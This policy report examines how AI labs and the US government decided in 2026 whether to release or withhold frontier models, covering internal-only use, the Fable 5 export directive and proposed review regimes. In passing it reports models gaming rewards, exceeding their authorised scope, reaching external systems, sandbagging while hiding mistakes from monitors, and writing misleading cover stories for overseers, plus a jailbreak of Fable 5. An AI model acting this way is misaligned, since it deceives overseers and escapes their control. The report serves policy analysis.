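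## Does keeping a model inside the laboratory reduce the danger?

A developer that withholds a model usually keeps using it. Staff may have it write software, run experiments or help build its successor. Withholding limits who can use a dangerous ability, but the ability still exists inside the company.

Keeping a model inside the laboratory protects people from misuse by outsiders. Criminals can't ask a model for help if they can't reach it, and a company can watch its own staff far more closely than millions of customers. Internal deployment offers much less protection if the model itself misbehaves or somebody steals the weights. Keeping models internal also makes it harder for outsiders to find out what the strongest ones can do.

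### Misbehaviour and theft

A model can cause damage without a malicious user. In July 2026, models that their developers were still testing reached external computer systems. Withholding a model from customers cannot prevent this, because it happens before any customer has access.

Suppose a model exceeds its permissions once in every 10,000 tasks. If staff gave it 50,000 tasks a day, this would happen about five times a day. If a general release raised the total to 50 million, it would happen about 5,000 times a day. Keeping the model inside the laboratory would therefore prevent nearly all of these failures. But the remaining five a day could be unusually serious, because a model used by its developer may have access to the company's security systems, the code that trains new models, or even its own weights.

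Withholding a model does not prevent theft either, and it may make the weights a more attractive target, since there is no legitimate way to use the model. A thief would also get the model without the misuse classifiers and monitoring that surround a public service. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei considered typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. The total doesn't show how many of those issues would have helped a thief, but after finding so many, the company should not be very confident that it has found them all.

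### The gap between internal and public models

According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its newest public model, and five days later revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics.

Anthropic described a similar case in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's staff heavily used an unreleased model, called Model 2, to write code, generate data and act as an agent. Anthropic saw a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks but had no plans to release the model. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release. A company can therefore keep a model internal for ordinary reasons, without having judged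 it too dangerous for the public.

The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic described it in a risk report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the 186-page report concluded that Anthropic did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Outsiders could examine the argument, but they couldn't test the model as they could one on general release. Zvi values these reports, which often contain facts that embarrass the companies, but doubts that legally requiring them could stop a determined company from gaming them.

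Regulators face this problem too, because a law that applies only at release would miss a model like Model 2. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice brief, that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models.

### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The Axios article relies on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. Some of them thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

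Part of their concern is that as models trained with reinforcement learning become more capable, they also get better at earning rewards by cheating, sometimes by getting around their safety restrictions. Developers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

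OpenAI's sandbagging experiment makes this more believable, since GPT-6 Astra hid most of its deliberate mistakes from a program that read its reasoning. But Astra was following instructions, while the sources seem to describe models that mislead their monitors without being told to. That would be considerably worse, and outsiders cannot check it.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses models itself. Anthropic also said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

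Two dozen sources is a lot for a news article but a small share of the two companies' staff, so it is unclear how common these views are. The article is good evidence of a serious internal debate but weaker evidence of how the models behave. Anthropic nevertheless concedes an important point in its reply. Keeping a model inside the company makes sense if the main worry is that customers would misuse it. But if the worry is that nobody can control the model, the staff who use it every day have the same problem, and the company would also need to restrict internal use or stop training such models.

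### Why three models stayed inside

In September, OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford explains that asking a system to achieve a goal does not give it permission to do whatever might help. For example, an agent asked to free up space on a computer should not delete files it has no permission to touch. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people even debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

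Anthropic's announcement on 30 November followed similar reasoning. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, according to Amodei's essay, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause is to last until the classifiers improve.

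In both cases, something fell short of a technical standard. People could have disagreed about the standard, but once the company had accepted it, the measurement largely settled the decision to withhold. More technical work could remove the obstacle. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for a different reason, which Gizmodo quotes as a "large increase in capabilities". The company had to choose which organisations would get the model, because no test of it could have shown which ones should.

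The contrast is only partial, because Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also waiting for better safeguards. Better safeguards could make a public version possible, but Anthropic would still have to decide who should have the unrestricted version.

Technical standards also leave room for judgment, especially when a company writes the standards it has to meet. Barez points out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. If a standard has no published pass mark, as with Anthropic's safeguards in June, outsiders can't tell whether a model has improved or the company has become less strict.

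Passing the test may not show that a model is safe either. Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause, and he wants evidence that the improvement holds in other situations. This concern applies especially to GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI saw more signs that it could tell when it was being tested.

### Decisions before release

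If a model can cause harm during testing or internal use, a review just before release comes too late. Developers had partly recognised this before 2026. METR found that safety policies called for testing models during training as well as before and after deployment. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during the development of any Critical-level model, whether or not the company planned to release it.

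By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had rules or temporary measures at four points:

| Decision point | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. |
| Before internal deployment | OpenAI requires a safety review. Anthropic limited the use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. |
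| Before a new model helps to build others | Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. |
| Before general release | OpenAI requires another safety review. Anthropic has paused new frontier releases until its misuse classifiers improve. |

OpenAI also requires safety cases, which put the burden of proof on the people who want to use a model to argue that it is safe enough. Compared with a safety case for public release, one for internal deployment depends less on whether strangers can jailbreak the model and more on whether monitors would notice if it tried to leave its test environment or interfere with the company's own systems.

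A developer deciding whether to start training has no new model to test and can only forecast what it will be able to do, perhaps from earlier models. Deciding this early can prevent more harm, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by asking whether the company itself is ready. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed training by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve the new model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic can measure some of its progress on security before training begins. It says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, but this is another standard without a numerical threshold.

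Before using an important new training method, Anthropic also checks whether it would make a model less safe or harder to monitor. This may be the best time to deal with hidden reasoning. If a method makes a model more capable but lets it do more of its thinking without writing it down, the company can reject the method before there is a finished model that staff want to use.

Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic does not use a new frontier model for research on improving the capabilities of later models until two weeks after training. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. The wait gives staff some time to find faults in a model before they use it to help develop the next one.

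Critics think two weeks is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes six more generations of Claude once AI can improve itself without human help. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days, and the actual slowdown would be smaller. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. At that rate, two weeks of research without any AI would set the company back by about one week, and Anthropic would lose even less because its researchers can still use the previous model. The wait is therefore more useful as time for testing than as a limit on the pace of development.

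Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can see when training begins. The company also decides itself which work counts as safety research under the 14-day rule. The post gives one reason to believe the delay is real, which is that Anthropic mentioned it in the prospectus for its share sale in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. This is better evidence than a blog post by the chief executive, but it shows only that Anthropic postponed something, not that the delay made its models safer.

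### The argument over internal-only use

Some of the people who spoke to Mills think the strongest models should stay inside the leading companies. The public could still benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A company might use an internal model to find a proof, check it and publish it, as OpenAI has done with hundreds of mathematical results. Readers could then use the proof without having access to a model that they could ask to write a cyberattack.

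Keeping a model inside the laboratory and sharing only its results works well when the results are easy to check and harmless to share. It works less well in cybersecurity, where a useful result is often a description of a flaw that attackers could exploit. The company also chooses which problems its model works on, so an outside scientist with an unusual but harmless question might never get an answer.

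The main argument against internal-only use is that it concentrates power. A company with the only copy of a very capable model could search other organisations' software for flaws, develop products faster than its competitors and use the model to build an even stronger one. If AI help doubled its pace of research, after a year it would be about a year of ordinary progress ahead of an equal competitor without that help. But the leading laboratories all have strong internal models, so the gap would mostly be between them and everyone else, including universities, smaller companies and most governments.

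A company that keeps a model to itself might also use it unchecked. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and a company has the most to gain from a powerful model when nobody else has one. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees, and that the Tennessee Holler, a news outlet, asked why companies should keep power over models they consider too dangerous to release.

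Releasing the model would be a poor remedy for this. A general paid service would give more people access but leave the company in control. Open weights would end that control but also give the model to attackers. Outsiders could instead inspect how the company uses its internal models. Embedded evaluators are a step toward that, although they don't yet have the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

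Internal-only use is easiest to defend for a short period, while a company repairs a specific fault and limits what its own staff can do with the model. Anthropic did both when it delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model to continue testing it. Internal-only use is much harder to defend when a company withholds a model from everyone else because it can't control the model, but keeps using it heavily to build the next one.

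## What happened when the US government decided who could use a model?

AI labs made almost all release decisions in 2026 themselves, but in June the US government intervened twice in two weeks. It issued an order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, and it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners first.

### The executive order of 2 June

The White House had objected to a plan to give 70 more organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It did approve a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecommunications company's access soon after the government asked. The growing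 list still damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Meanwhile, the White House was writing rules for testing such models. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that President Trump cancelled a signing planned for 21 May because he did not want to endanger the US lead over China. The Washington Times (2026) adds that the draft would have invited companies to give the government 90 days of early access. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, reportedly opposed it, while OpenAI supported it. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that shortened the early access period to 30 days.

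The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer can choose those partners together with officials. Because the partners get the model before the public does, the public may wait considerably longer than 30 days.

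Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House also wrote on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, which it called "government overreach". Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models.

### The directive of 12 June

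A source close to Anthropic says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government several times it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that officials did not object. After the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call about another subject with White House officials, who referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every laboratory's best models. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios.

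Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

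Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by shutting everyone out. By about 10 p.m., nobody could use either model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it disagreed with recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, since none can prevent every jailbreak.

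### The legal power behind it

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal grounds he cited. The first is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets it require licences for items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

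Neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. Its Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and a bill to change this was still before Congress.

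Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a related objection. A deemed export requires the release of technology, and a Fable user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or code. The department could reply that a rival can train a copy on a very large number of answers, a method called distillation. But the rules exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the risk of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

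Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave the department factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but that worry is a weak justification for a worldwide rule. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's legal authority.

### What officials left unexplained

Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* notes that Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity or the meeting with Jassy. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

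On 18 June four House members from both parties sent him twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), including which evaluations he had relied on, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, addressed some of these questions at a hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that other departments had not reviewed it because the law did not require them to. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

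The largest gap is what officials learned in the three days after the launch. They knew on 9 June that Fable 5 was a safeguarded version of a very capable model, and they let the release go ahead. If they then learned only of the jailbreak, the case for the directive depends on how serious the jailbreak was. If they had other evidence, such as the unauthorised Chinese access mentioned in press reports, they did not give it to Anthropic on the day of the directive.

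### How the two models returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access first. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

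By then Anthropic had trained a new misuse classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

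The law firm Spencer Fane called this outcome a ceasefire (*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026), which seems right because the government withdrew the controls without giving up the power it had claimed. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools" to use if they did not follow the process in the June order. A company that expects an export directive if it refuses will struggle to treat that process as voluntary. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the government had created a "de-facto licensing regime".

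### GPT-5.6 and the customer list

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to release the model in stages. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

The preview began on 26 June. Bloomberg counted 20 partners, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, and OpenAI had told the government who they were. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

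OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives that concern some support. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and parts of attacks without assembling a complete attack by itself, and OpenAI judged it below its Critical threshold. Whether Sol counts as "Mythos-like" depends on the test used, and officials had not published a definition.

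OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wider release, but warned that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, foreign partners and many defenders. According to TechCentral, Altman thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked "the government picking the customers". A government laboratory can test a model without deciding which companies may buy it, and the two jobs require quite different knowledge. But critics also objected when Anthropic chose its own partners for Mythos Preview with no outside mandate.

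The administration approved a broad release, and OpenAI began it on 9 July, Quartz (2026) reports.

### The unpublished framework

The government finished its voluntary framework by the early August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. It then decided not to publish the framework. The Next Web reports that the tests of cyber ability and the threshold for coverage are classified but the framework itself is not. An official said this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

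Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. The review can last up to 30 days, during which the models stay in high-security environments with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. Several officials take part in the review, and no single office runs it. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

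The best argument for secrecy is that developers could misuse the tests. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could help malicious developers evaluate and improve their own systems. Developers who knew the exact tasks could also train a model to pass them.

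Semafor offered a different defence in August. It acknowledged that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret, but thought critics were wrong to suspect the government of hiding a finished method, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". Nobody can certify a model as safe, and in Semafor's view the main purpose is to give the government a head start on new abilities. Some would be useful for its own cyber operations, so it would want to keep them private anyway.

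Both arguments justify hiding test questions and some results, but they don't explain why the public can't know who makes the decision, how long it may take or how officials choose the trusted partners. If the method is immature, publishing the procedure would let outside researchers help improve it. If the government wants early access partly for its own operations, it has an interest in the outcome, which makes outside checks more important.

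*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that left- and right-wing groups have jointly asked the White House to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### From September to December

Later measures relied more on the companies. On 29 September six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). They agreed to monitor their models, check their controls internally, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate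 federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, so its report would be due around the beginning of February 2027.

The government's main civilian testing body has weakened. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISI, now called CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

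Congress may demand more information. Democrats won both chambers in November, and many have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Five tests

A government can be right to restrict a model and still do it badly. Even without knowing how dangerous Fable 5 was, people can judge whether officials stated their criteria, had good evidence, treated companies equally, acted at a sensible speed and allowed an appeal.

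The directive fails on criteria. An official told Axios afterwards that Mythos had set the bar, and that anything at or above it would need to go through the administration so that the government could first strengthen its own defences. This is a sensible aim, but it describes a model's ability, and officials had known about that ability before the launch. Anthropic had no way of knowing which jailbreak would lead to a recall. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points:

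- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily others could find it

A scale like this would give both sides something definite to argue about. Anthropic would benefit from a lenient version, so an independent body should set the levels.

On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about the jailbreak itself. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally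 ask. The marginal risk from this technique was therefore probably close to zero.

Officials could answer that a small weakness in the safeguards suggests larger ones. The UK AI Security Institute had already found a way to sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been "overly confident", and that a prompt pause or repair would have prevented the directive. The reasoning behind OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule also supports stopping first and investigating afterwards. But this argument holds only if an investigation follows and others can examine its results. Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that evaluates models, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. It is hard to see how that finding would have supported a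 recall.

Many people suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. Before Mythos Preview, the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models because Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The commentator thezvi acknowledges in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that the limits on GPT-5.6 count against this suspicion. Still, the government sent OpenAI a request before its model launched, whereas it gave Anthropic an order after its model was already out. GPT-5.5, which could reproduce what Amazon had found, stayed on sale throughout.

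The August framework creates new inequalities. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that three of the largest laboratories commented on the draft, while smaller ones complain that they can't read the rules. The framework also excludes open models, even though review before publication is most valuable for them because nobody can recall them afterwards.

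The government acted very quickly, with about a day between Jassy's call and the shutdown, but it took 18 days to lift the controls. That was slow, given that the jailbreak had revealed no capability that weaker models lacked. The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 was easier to defend because OpenAI used the time for further testing. Thezvi thinks the first few weeks of a review do little harm, because developers need some of that time for other preparations, but that delays of several months would threaten the US lead. If open-weight models are about four months behind, a 30-day review takes up about a quarter of the period in which restricting a closed model does the most good. The review also doesn't slow development inside the laboratory, so the gap between internal and public models grows.

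The present arrangement is weakest on appeals. Applications for ordinary export licences also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval. The June order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. In practice, Anthropic had to negotiate, and it had senior technical staff in Washington within two days. A start-up with twenty employees could not count on the same attention, and customers who lost access took no part in the talks. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Any bill to replace the present arrangement would have to settle who hears a complaint, how soon, and whether the model stays offline in the meantime.

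## Which institutions could make release decisions, and how would they work?

No US law gives anyone the job of approving an AI model before release, so officials who wanted to stop Fable 5 in June had to use export rules. Several other arrangements are now in force or have been proposed.

| Design | Who decides | Evidence | Time | Power to block | Review of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
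| Mandatory CAISI review (proposed) | CAISI | Its own tests and classified information | Before release, with no agreed limit | Yes | Not settled |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary steps in | Reports from licensed private verifiers | 72 hours to report an imminent danger | Yes, in an emergency | Hearing, then federal courts |
| EU AI Act | The developer, unless the European Commission steps in | The developer's documents and the Commission's own evaluations | No fixed time | Yes, backed by fines | EU courts |
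| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | The developer | Published frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | Deadlines for incident reports only | No | Courts, if a state sues |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | What evaluators see inside the company | Continuous | No | None |
| White House Accord | The developer | Internal checks and outside auditors | None stated | No | A committee of the company's board |

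Only mandatory review would require outside approval before a release. Under the other five designs, the developer decides, and outsiders can at most inform or overrule its decision.

### Mandatory review by CAISI

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, proposes that every frontier model pass a review before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could run the review and block any model that failed. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and any decision to block would have a time limit. Because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, Sexton expects it to get classified information about threats more easily than a private company could.

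CAISI currently has no power to block anything, and developers choose whether to submit their models. Its new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most proposals still use the old one. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million a year, which is higher than the Associated Press figure, and thinks it needs at least $100 million.

CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of CAISI's parent institute became acting director. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*), but none of the AI bills that the committee cleared over the summer had reached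 the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further than Sexton. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes her plan to make AI companies obtain federal charters and renew them every ten years. High-risk systems would go through tests in isolated government facilities before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns.

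### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would rely on private companies instead. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, given the probability and size of both.

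That is almost the same as comparing expected harm with forgone benefit, so verifiers would have the same trouble with tiny probabilities. Each verifier would propose its own methods when applying for a licence, and two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out harm spread across many smaller incidents. It covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If a model helped criminals carry out 300 attacks that each did $5 million in damage, the total would be $1.5 billion, but none of the attacks would meet the definition. Many medium-sized attacks may be the most likely harm from a model that finds software flaws.

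The process would run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
3. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
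4. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days.
5. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
6. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding, and the developer can challenge it in court.

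Developers would separately have 72 hours to report their own serious incidents, such as theft of a model's weights. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that an earlier draft allowed 15 days and that most reportable events need not cause any harm. An agent opening files on a government portal without permission might count as a "loss of control", but the bill does not define that term.

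An emergency order would be a clear improvement on the Fable 5 directive. The Secretary would have to give reasons, say what would end the order and defend the evidence at a hearing. But courts normally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, so an order of the same length could end before any judge could review it. The bill would make these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who cited foreign espionage instead might still use export rules.

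Sexton mainly criticizes the bill for not requiring anyone to decide, before a model's release, whether to block it. The developer only has to publish a report on the model by the time it launches. A verifier that found its last report out of date would have seven days to say so, and by then the model could already have launched. Emergency orders also require an imminent danger. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

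On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. A competing bill would give the emergency power to the Homeland Security Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill would also require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, but no developer could shut down copies of published weights.

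Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act quickly, it would take effect slowly. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. A law passed in March 2027 might not require anyone to have a verifier until late August 2028 or later. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) shows that the June draft put CAISI's director in charge of licensing. The July bill gives that job to a new under secretary, but provides for the under secretary's office only in a definition. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises this.

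### European law, state law and voluntary promises

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

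This is the strongest power over general-purpose models now in force in any of the six designs, but it doesn't require approval before release. A developer can also avoid the rules by not offering a model in Europe. European defenders would then lack the model, while attackers elsewhere could still use it against them.

The three state laws mostly produce information. California requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the original FRONTIER Act targeted all three laws because it would have barred states from adding their own duties in these areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group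 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the November revisions would keep any state law that protects people more than the federal one.

Embedded evaluators can see problems that a report written every six months would miss, because they watch decisions as the company makes them. But the company lets them in by choice, and they cannot stop a release. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right to access staff, systems and unredacted records, and would require them to report any important limit on that access. A similar right would make embedded evaluators much more useful.

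The White House Accord uses outside auditors but also leaves the release decision with the company. It may be most useful as a source of evidence for somebody else's decision, if the auditors' findings are shared outside the company.

### The safety case as the decision file

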